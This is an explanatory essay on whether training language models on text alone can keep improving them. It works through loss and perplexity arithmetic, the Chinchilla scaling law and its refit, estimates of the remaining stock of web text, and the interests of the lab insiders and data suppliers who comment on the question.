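# Can training on language alone keep improving AI? The views of people who work with frontier labs

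## What language-only training is, and who is speaking about it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing and code until it predicts well, then train it further to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. For years, each generation improved largely because developers used more text, larger models and more computing power. People who build these models, or who do business with the builders, now disagree about whether training on language alone can keep improving them.

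Some of the disagreement arises because people use "language-only training" to mean different things. One speaker means only the first stage of training, another means every stage as long as it happens in text, and a third is contrasting text with pictures, video and physical experience. Evidence that settles the question for one meaning may not settle it for the others.

### How developers make a language model

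A separate program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, so nobody has to label the text. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how much each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, contributed to the error, and the program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. This repeats over trillions of tokens.

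This first stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, because many documents on the internet are lists of questions.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, summarizes the training process in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published in November 2026. A developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a large unstructured dataset, and then applies prompting, finetuning or reinforcement learning to draw out particular abilities. He calls the pretrained model a "compressor", which is equivalent to a predictor. Storing a token takes one bit if the model assigned it a probability of 50%, and two bits if the probability was 25%, so better predictions produce a smaller file.

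Everything after pretraining is post-training. Part of it resembles pretraining on a small scale, with the developer collecting example answers and training the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead learns from scored attempts of its own. Suppose it attempts one mathematics problem sixteen times and an automatic checker accepts four. The training program makes the token sequences in those four more probable and those in the other twelve less probable, then moves on to the next problem. No human has to write any of the solutions. The task and its scoring method together make up an RL environment, which can be as small as one equation or as large as a simulated office with email and spreadsheets.

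Writers disagree about what RL adds, and their choice of verb often shows their position. Pachocki writes of eliciting "latent capabilities", suggesting that the ability is already in the base model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes RL as teaching models to solve science problems and write code. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) is closer to Pachocki, arguing in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software around the model, with its tools and files) lets the model apply it.

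Product names hide these stages. According to the chip and AI analysts at SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training. Microsoft AI (2026) separates the stages more openly in its technical report on the model MAI-Thinking-1. It describes a deliberately simple approach to scaling up pretraining, followed by RL designed for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". In a log-linear climb, the score rises by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. Pachocki concedes that newer methods can blur the boundary between the stages.

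### How to compute a loss

Developers judge a base model mainly by its loss, also called log-perplexity, on text kept out of the training data. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas behind much of the industry's planning, predict this loss from model size, data and computing power. The loss can be calculated by hand for a short sentence, such as Raschka's example "I really like chocolate". The probabilities below are made up for illustration, and the calculation skips the first word because nothing comes before it.

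| Token to predict | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| really | 5% | 3.00 |
| like | 30% | 1.20 |
| chocolate | 2% | 3.91 |

The logarithms add up to 8.11, and dividing by three tokens gives a loss of 2.70. In general, for N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A perfect forecast (p = 1) adds nothing, while a token that the model thought had one chance in ten thousand adds 9.2.

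Raising e to the power of minus the loss turns the loss back into a probability. Here e^−2.70 is about 0.067, so the model gave the right token a probability of roughly 7% on average. This is a geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three probabilities), and very low probabilities pull it down more than they pull down the ordinary average, which is 12%. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean, about 15, so the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

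A loss of 0.913, close to the figure of about 0.91 that Pachocki gives for GPT-4 on OpenAI's main test set, corresponds to a probability of e^−0.913, or about 40%, per token. A loss of 0.80 corresponds to about 45%. This small difference compounds over a passage of a hundred tokens, so the model with the lower loss gives the true text a probability some 80,000 times higher.

A model's loss depends on the text it is tested on and on the tokenizer. OpenAI's test set comes from the company's own codebase, and code is full of repeated names and fixed syntax, so 40% there and 7% on a remark about chocolate don't show which model is better. If another tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and the model is practically certain of the second piece once it has the first, the same total of 8.11 is spread over four tokens and the loss falls to 2.03, although the model has learned nothing.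 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that laboratories may need to report bits per byte instead. That measure divides by the length of the raw text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of post-training. Kaplan stresses that it does not depend on the RL stage. Pachocki similarly says that chain-of-thought reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers, greatly increases what a model can do but leaves the loss unchanged.

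### What "language-only" can refer to

The narrowest claim is that pretraining larger models on more human-written text, with more computing power, will keep producing better base models. The argument that usable text is running out is directly relevant to this claim, and so are the laboratories' loss curves, because loss describes the base model. But the curves are an imperfect test, because pretraining data at the frontier is no longer just human writing. An OpenAI job advertisement for the team that prepares its training data lists "synthesizing data" among the duties, along with building "VQ representations". VQ stands for vector quantization, which turns continuous material into entries from a fixed codebook. Developers commonly use it to feed images or sound to a model as if they were tokens. A falling loss at OpenAI therefore shows that pretraining is improving, but not how much of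 the improvement comes from human writing.

A broader claim also includes RL, provided that the tasks, attempts and scores are all text or code. A model that learns to prove theorems against an automatic checker never sees a picture, but it learns from verdicts on its own attempts, which no library contains. The difference between this claim and the narrow one can be very large in practice. Kaplan's figures, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports them in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), give GPT-4o and o1 nearly the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores far higher on an index that combines many capability tests. Someone who looked only at the base models would conclude that progress had stopped between the two, even though the finished model had improved. The dispute over building models for size or for a purpose concerns this broader claim, as does the question of whether practice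 on chosen tasks produces general ability.

Another claim is that text as a medium, whatever the quantity or training method, carries enough about the world for a model to learn what it needs without images, video, sound or physical action. People who argue that writing leaves something out are disputing this claim. *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, is an example. It looks to models that can simulate the effects of actions, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* (2026). Whether text is running out is a separate question, since someone could believe there is enough for decades and still think it is the wrong material.

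Few leading systems are trained on language alone, and they now take in images as well as text. The Decoder mentions researchers who give AI models photographs of their laboratory experiments to evaluate. This makes claims about language-only training hard to test at the frontier. When a model that has also trained on pictures succeeds at something, that doesn't show that language would have been enough. OpenAI's loss test has the same problem, because the test consists of code but the model's training may have included much else.

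### The practitioners and their interests

"Practitioner" here means someone who builds frontier models, works in partnership with a company that does, has left such a company, or sells it training material. Their views deserve attention mostly because they can see measurements that outsiders often can't. Laboratories usually treat pretraining measurements as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026) notes, so outsiders work with whatever the companies release. When OpenAI published its figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted 13 base models by date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Raschka still wanted a version of OpenAI's data with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without it, readers can see that the models improved over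 time but not how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs.

The same people also have something to sell.

| Who | Role | What they can see | What they sell or stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist, OpenAI | OpenAI's base models, including unreleased ones | OpenAI's models, and its value to investors |
| Jared Kaplan | Co-founder and chief science officer, Anthropic | Anthropic's base models and their training | Anthropic's models, and since November 2026 its share price |
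| Mustafa Suleyman | Head of Microsoft's AI division | Microsoft's own models, and OpenAI's test set by permission | Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, and models that compete with OpenAI's |
| Will DePue, Andrew Ho, Ilya Sutskever | Former OpenAI staff | OpenAI's internal work until each of them left | For Ho, RL datasets; for Sutskever, a rival laboratory |
| Mercor, Surge AI | Suppliers to the laboratories | What laboratories order, and how models do on the tasks supplied | Expert-made data and RL environments |

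Pachocki and Kaplan are the best placed to know and have the most obvious stake, since their companies need customers and investors to expect better models. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the numbers also has a disadvantage, because they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Kaplan's position is further complicated because Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026). Mowshowitz expected securities law to keep the company from releasing comparable figures until a quiet period ended on 14 December, but Kaplan published on 4 December. Both men were writing about which measurement the industry should use to limit its own pace. Any such limit would apply to their own companies and their rivals, which may affect what they say about what loss can and cannot measure.

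Suleyman is both a partner and a competitor of OpenAI. Microsoft has invested more than $11 billion in OpenAI, according to a company profile by The Information, while his own division says it developed MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch. OpenAI also let Microsoft score its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's private test set, an arrangement Suleyman calls a "special case". The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the results are directly comparable.

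Former staff can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until he left in May 2024, after almost a decade (Hetzner, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, 2024). That was about four months before OpenAI released o1, its first model to rely heavily on RL for reasoning. He then raised $1 billion for his own company (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Plugs the Holes In its $1 Billion App-Developer Business*, 2024), so he too has investors who need a reason to back something other than OpenAI.

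Ho's inside knowledge is much more recent. He left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, so he was there for part of the faster fall in loss that Cotra and Denain date from February of that year. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he was starting a company to sell RL datasets to frontier laboratories, with long scientific reasoning tasks and statistical analysis among its first products. It also reports that he held about $700,000 of OpenAI shares, which he could not sell until after a stock-market listing. His criticism of OpenAI's valuation carries some weight because it goes against his own financial interest, but his claim that the laboratories lack the right training data helps make the case for his product.

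Mercor and Surge AI have that second interest without the first. They provide specialists who write examples, grade answers and build tasks, and they earn more if laboratories conclude that general-purpose text is no longer enough. A headline in The Information describes Mercor's fast growth as reliant on the biggest AI companies. These suppliers learn from their orders where the laboratories think their models are weak, which is valuable evidence about demand. But they do not need to see a base model's loss to fill those orders, and they cannot tell from the orders whether pretraining has slowed or the customer is spending more on everything.

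## Diminishing returns, plateaus and hard limits

In the autumn of 2024, headlines declared scaling dead because companies were reportedly getting too little return from ever larger pretraining runs. A year later, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* found many industry watchers unconvinced. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "wall", which people use for at least five different situations. One of them concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks.

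| What "a wall" can mean | What happens | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Each extra unit of data or computing power brings a smaller improvement | Better methods, or a willingness to keep paying more |
| A missing input | Improvement stops because chips, text or something else has run short | More of that input |
| The irreducible loss | The model predicts as well as anything could, and only chance in the data remains | Different data, or more context for each prediction |
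| A full benchmark | Models score near the top of a test, which then can't separate them | A harder test |
| A cost limit | Further gains are possible but cost more than they earn | Cheaper computing, or customers who will pay more |

A developer can be in several of these situations at once. One formula from 2022 covers diminishing returns, missing inputs and the irreducible loss.

### The scaling law of 2022

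Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another name for weights), and they trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The team then looked for a formula that would reproduce the losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The paper gives the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

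E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would incur because text is partly unpredictable. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from the model's limited size. The data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text, with each token seen about once.

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a size term of about 0.05 and a data term of about 0.25. For Chinchilla, DeepMind used the same computing power to train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term rises to 0.08, but the data term falls to 0.16, so the predicted loss drops from about 1.99 to about 1.94. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and people now call the formula the Chinchilla law.

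Diminishing returns follow from the exponents. Doubling the text multiplies the data term by 2^−0.28, or 0.82, so each doubling removes 18% of what remains. Each halving of the term takes about twelve times as much text as the last. Hoffmann and colleagues hoped that later methods would raise the exponents. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this for the data exponent, which it derives from two properties of the text: how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer, and how fast the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. If that is right, raising that exponent would require different data. But the paper measured these properties on Wikipedia articles and a collection of machine-written children's stories, both far simpler than the mixtures that frontier labs use.

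The formula also produces a plateau when one input runs short. Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens, uses each once and can buy any number of chips. As the model grows, the size term shrinks towards zero but the data term stays at 0.084, so the loss levels off near 1.77. More text would lower the loss again, but someone watching only model size would mistake the plateau for a hard limit. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a stricter version of the law in which only the larger of the two terms counts, so enlarging the model does not lower the loss at all once data is the bottleneck.

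A shortage of chips can also limit pretraining. According to Transformer, earlier GPT generations were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations of pretraining to continue the pattern. Instead, it used fewer than its predecessor. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and for answering users. Researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance, so OpenAI had less reason to commit that many chips to pretraining.

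### What twenty times as much text would buy

The data term can be used to estimate how much more text helps. For 15 trillion tokens, the term is 410.7 / (15 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.084. For 300 trillion tokens, which is in the range of some estimates of all usable public text, it is about 0.036. Twenty times the text therefore lowers the loss by 0.048, which raises the average probability of the correct token by about 5%. If the developer also makes the model twenty times larger to keep pace, training requires about 400 times as much computation, since it takes roughly 6 × N × D operations.

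Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a fault in these constants when they tried to reproduce them in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper by reading each point's position and converting its colour into a loss. The published formula fitted these points badly, for two reasons. DeepMind had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best answer, as the original team later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit has a higher floor, of 1.82, and a data term of 2085.43/D^0.3658.

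| Constants | Floor E | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | Data term at 300 trillion tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.084 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.072 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.021 |

The refit cuts the value of the extra text by more than half. Yet the two formulas give nearly the same loss within the range of the experiments. For a model with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the printed constants give 2.39 and the refit gives 2.37. In the printed formula, a good deal of that loss is removable error above a low floor. The refit has a higher floor, which leaves less to remove. Small training runs are poor evidence of which floor is right, because the two curves are nearly the same over the range those runs cover.

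The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which went up to about 500 billion tokens. Its figures of 15 trillion and 300 trillion tokens are 30 and 600 times as large. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 on the floor alone, which is larger than the whole gain of 0.021 that their constants predict. The formula supports the claim that adding text brings smaller and smaller gains, but it can't show whether a frontier laboratory would gain 0.02 or 0.05 from more text.

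Newer work confirms this weakness. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) re-examined the original DeepMind runs and found that the formula describes them well as a whole, but when it was fitted to the smaller runs and used to predict the larger ones, the errors grew with the gap in computing power. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a replacement and compares the two formulas on several sets of training runs. On one set, the new formula cuts the error within the fitted range from 0.77 to 0.41 on the paper's scale, but for the most distant predictions the two are almost level, at 2.46 and 2.32. When fitted to a sparser selection of runs, the new formula did much better on distant predictions as well, with an error of 1.57 against 9.82.

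The law's advice about how to divide a budget has proved more reliable than its predicted losses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically that the best ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't depend on E, the floor on loss, and that it stays nearly constant as budgets grow if the exponents a and b are about equal. The refit meets this condition, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, and gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The faulty constants give about 70. A developer can therefore use the law to divide a budget between parameters and tokens without relying on its estimate of E.

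### Where the floor is

The floor exists because the preceding text doesn't always determine the next word. After "My sister's name is", no amount of training on other people's writing makes the next word certain. If the name appears two pages earlier and the model can read that far back, it becomes easy to predict. The floor therefore depends on how much context the model has, as well as on the text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* measured this dependence with several kinds of model. With enough training data, they converged on the same curve, in which uncertainty fell as context grew. This is good evidence that the curve is a property of the text and not of the model.

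*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* splits the floor along similar lines, into a "resolvable" part and a "subjective" part. Adding parameters or training data changes neither part. Richer context can help with the resolvable part, but if a job requires better predictions than the subjective part allows, the paper recommends redefining the job and leaving the subjective part to people.

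Estimates of the floor's height vary widely. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. That is only about 7% below the loss of the best model it measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, which reached 0.638. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a higher loss of 0.682. The test gave the models only 512 bytes of context, less than a hundred English words, and any predictor with so little context has to guess much of the next word. The small gap therefore doesn't show that open models have little room left to improve. The paper also treats its floor as a working value and repeats calculations with a floor as high as Kimi's score.

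The estimated floor on loss depends as much on the choice of formula as on the choice of data. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two laws to the losses of models trained on programs. The Chinchilla form gave a floor well above zero, while the Farseer form, which allows a floor of zero, gave one close to zero. The paper's defence of the second result is that in any finite dataset, a long enough passage occurs only once and so has only one continuation. But that argument applies to a fixed collection of files. A programmer could continue a new file in many ways, and a model that has only memorised the old files could not use them to predict which.

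Even researchers who use such estimates treat them cautiously. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares two designs for models that handle pictures and text. It assumes that both designs share a floor because they train on the same data with the same objective. It also repeats its fits with other values for the floor, noting that such constants are sensitive to the sample and the formula. It checks its predictions over a fivefold increase in computing power, a far shorter extrapolation than the one from DeepMind's experiments to 300 trillion tokens.

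None of these numbers applies to the frontier labs' own measurements. OpenAI's recent losses of less than 0.8 are well under Hoffmann and colleagues' floor of 1.69, but the figures don't conflict, because OpenAI tests on code, which is easier to predict. Chinchilla's own loss was 0.337 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 0.667 on ordinary web pages. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki says the company doesn't know the inherent entropy of its test data. Any claim about how close frontier pretraining is to its floor is therefore a guess.

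### Why ability doesn't follow loss in a straight line

Suppose a task has a hundred steps, each with one right choice, and a single mistake spoils the result. The model's chance of succeeding is the probability it gives to the right choice at each step, raised to the hundredth power.

| Probability of the right choice at each step | Loss per step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
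| 50% | 0.693 | practically zero |
| 95% | 0.051 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 90% |

Loss falls by 0.64 between the top two rows, but a user would see the model fail both times. A further fall of 0.04 makes the model succeed about a third of the time, and the last fall, of less than 0.01, makes it fairly dependable. Real jumps are less tidy, because steps are not independent and a model can correct itself. But the example shows how an ability can seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. It also shows why a small fall near the lowest possible loss (zero here, since every step has one right answer) can matter more than a large fall far from it.

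Averaging can also make a large improvement look small. If one token in a thousand depends on following a difficult argument, and a new model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.0045. Slightly better prediction of commas could lower the average by the same amount.

Some abilities also get worse before they get better, or just get worse. A model that knows a famous quotation very well may complete it from memory when the user has asked for a different ending. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists such cases among the reasons task performance remains hard to predict, even with carefully chosen scoring methods. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how pretraining loss relates to task performance in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They found a close fit to a straight-line trend, after the usual mathematical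 transformations, in only 39% of cases, and minor changes to the experimental setup could alter the trend completely.

This is compatible with a result that *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes. Mayilvahanan and others found that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Models with equal loss can have equal abilities even if the curve connecting loss to ability bends unexpectedly. The condition about data is hard to meet at the frontier, where laboratories keep changing what they train on. It also helps explain how Kaplan can call loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, and still object to basing an industry-wide limit on it.

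Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, and each small gain to bring a larger leap in intelligence. This is plausible because models learn common words and grammar early, so the errors that remain should increasingly involve things that are hard to work out. But some of those errors will concern rare names and obscure facts, and removing them makes a model better informed without making it much better at reasoning. The floor is also unknown, so it is unclear how much of the removable error a given drop in loss eliminates. If the floor on OpenAI's test were 0.6, going from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the removable error, but if it were 0.2, the same step would remove a sixth.

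The evidence for larger leaps is mostly about timing. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz accepts this account but doubts that it establishes a cause, because everything about the models was improving at the same time.

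### Full benchmarks and cost limits

A benchmark can stop showing progress while models continue to improve. Once a model solves nearly every task, a better one has little room to score higher, and the difference between 97% and 98% may only reflect faulty questions. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a related problem with METR's chart of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader. The score rose instead of levelling off, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving too few that it failed.

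A cost limit depends on prices and customers as much as on models. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) compares language models to airliners. In the 1960s Boeing mainly wanted to build a supersonic passenger aircraft, and the 747 was something of a side project. Supersonic flight worked, but halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the extra expense and noise, and today's airliners still resemble the 747. Raffel cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training frontier models grows about fivefold a year, and asks when the improvement will no longer justify the cost.

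He also cites a figure that complicates the comparison. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months, so matching last year's abilities takes about a third as much this year. That makes progress cheaper for a frontier laboratory, but it also makes catching up cheaper for everyone else, which limits what the laboratory can charge for its lead. Raffel suspects that a "good enough" model is much smaller than the current largest ones. He may well be right for recipes and small programming jobs. His argument is weaker for work that no existing model can do, because nobody yet knows what customers would pay for it.

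### A model that improves without anyone noticing

A developer's pretraining loss could fall by the same amount every year without users noticing any difference between the old and new models. GPT-4.5 came fairly close to this in February 2025. According to figures from Kaplan reported by IT之家, its loss was 0.876, compared with about 0.904 for GPT-4o. It also scored ten points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined index Kaplan uses. But the public received it poorly, and You believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

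The imagined developer hasn't reached the irreducible loss, because the loss is still falling, and no missing input has halted progress. Returns may well be diminishing, but a yearly curve alone isn't enough to tell. Returns per unit of computing power are shrinking quickly if each equal step took five times as much as the one before, but not if a better algorithm produced the steps with the same amount each time.

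Users may report no difference between the two models for several reasons. Their requests may be too easy. Someone who wants a taco recipe already got a good one from the old model, so no improvement in loss will show up there. Their requests may also be so long and difficult that both models fail, as with the hundred-step task at 50% and 95% accuracy per step. In that case, the next small fall in loss could make a difference that users notice. Telling these explanations apart requires tasks of graded difficulty, and is part of the wider question of how to distinguish a temporary stall from a structural limit.

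Differences in post-training can also hide improvements in the base model, because users compare finished products. This probably explains part of GPT-4.5's reception, because o1 was already out and had more reinforcement learning, though its loss was higher.

If users see no difference between a new model and the last one and won't pay more for it, the developer can become unable to afford the next training run while loss is still falling.

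## The argument that usable text is running out

Even a developer who can afford any number of chips can't train on text that doesn't exist. Will DePue, in *A Stargate for Data*, calls the internet a "one-time civilizational subsidy" to AI and warns that developers will soon reach the end of it. The argument that pretraining will therefore stop improving has four steps:

1. The stock of useful public text is finite.
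2. Training sets grow faster than people write.
3. Nothing can replace new human text.
4. So the gains from pretraining must end.

DePue, who used to work at OpenAI, doesn't take the last step. He expects laboratories to keep going by spending far more on data.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022), an Epoch AI paper that they rewrote in 2024. Nobody has counted the web directly, so they start from the estimated size of Google's index and assume that its pages resemble those in Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages.

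| Step | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw stock of tokens | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Share good enough to train on | not given | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from training on the same text repeatedly | not given | 3 to 5 times |

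Multiplying the central values in the first three rows gives 438 trillion tokens. The published median is higher, presumably because the team ran the calculation over the full ranges, and the range for the number of pages extends much further above its central value than below it. The usable share comes from filtering experiments. In one of them, models did best after the researchers removed nine tenths of the raw text.

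After both adjustments, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in their summary of the revised paper, put the "effective" stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That total counts usable text three to five times, because developers can train on it more than once, so the stock of distinct text is only 60 to 100 trillion tokens. The blog Educating Silicon did its own inventory and got a similar range, 60 to 160 trillion, for all high-quality web text. DePue quotes the effective figure as if it were the amount of distinct text when he writes that about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text exist.

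The 2022 version of the paper predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half of a good training set had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens. The web had hardly grown by then, but researchers considered more of its text useful. Experiments had shown that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other experiments had shown that models could train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

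The stock is finite, but its size depends on what developers can do with it. Villalobos and colleagues also made an estimate from the number of internet users and how much each one writes. By this estimate, people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024 alone, more than all the distinct public text that passes the quality filters. Most of these tokens went into places that search engines don't index, such as social media and private messages.

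### How fast training sets are growing

Epoch AI's staff have given several growth rates for training data. Villalobos and colleagues found that the datasets of notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor in April 2024 that training data was growing by 200% a year, or threefold, while the internet was growing by about 7%. In Epoch's table of notable models, the figure is 3.7-fold a year.

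Estimates of the web's growth are all far lower. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because pages disappear nearly as fast as people add them. Villalobos and colleagues allow for growth of 0% to 10% a year.

The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens when the team made its forecast, and growing 2.4-fold a year, they would pass 300 trillion in about four years. The full model, which also allows for limits on computing power, gives a median exhaustion date of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author who also worked on the refit of the Chinchilla law, compared the process to a "literal gold rush" in Fortune (2024). He has since left Epoch to help run Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces and training data for AI developers, so he now sells a possible substitute for web text.

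Developers have since disclosed training sets well below the forecast.

| Model | Release or report | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.37 trillion |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion, including images |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
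| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 17 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

The figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI's table. The last three come from the developers' reports, which are *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026). If the 3.7-fold trend had continued from Llama 3, the largest sets would have reached about 200 trillion tokens by April 2026. The largest disclosed set of 2026 was a sixth of that size, and slightly smaller than Qwen3's from 2025. From Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, training sets grew about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would need more than five years to reach 300 trillion tokens.

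These comparisons are rough. Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, so the text it counts as 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion in the tokenizers its developers compared it with. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b without explaining the number. It may have inferred that figure from training computation, since it lists only 23 trillion for a smaller model OpenAI released the same day. More seriously, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their main models' training sets, which could be much larger.

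Part of the demand for text also comes from developers' choice to "overtrain" smaller models, which are cheaper to run for customers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, while the optimum under the Chinchilla law is about 20. The same computation could have trained a conventional model of about 280 billion parameters on under 6 trillion tokens. A developer short of text could train a larger model on less text and pay more to run it. Villalobos and colleagues project that developers would exhaust the stock in 2027 with fivefold overtraining and in 2025 with hundredfold overtraining. In 2025, no disclosed training set came near the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens.

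Training sets have still grown much faster than the public web. The recent slowdown delays the point at which they become as large as the web, possibly into the 2030s, but does not prevent them from reaching it.

### Private archives, licences and scanned books

Public web pages are only part of what people have written. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms together hold around a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and that messaging services hold about as many. Adding both to the indexed web would bring the raw total to about three quadrillion, but would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because they project that demand will more than double every year. They also doubt that developers could use much of this text, because using people's messages would seriously violate their privacy and competing companies control the platforms.

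Business archives may be more promising. Educating Silicon estimates that there are about 20 trillion tokens of private code, compared with less than 1 trillion of public code. DePue also points to archives held by universities, governments and individuals, and expects laboratories to license such collections or create new ones, as Anthropic did by scanning books. A reader replying to his essay pointed out that scarcity makes companies' records more valuable, which gives them more reason to refuse to license them, and that companies may change suppliers if they suspect a laboratory of training on their data.

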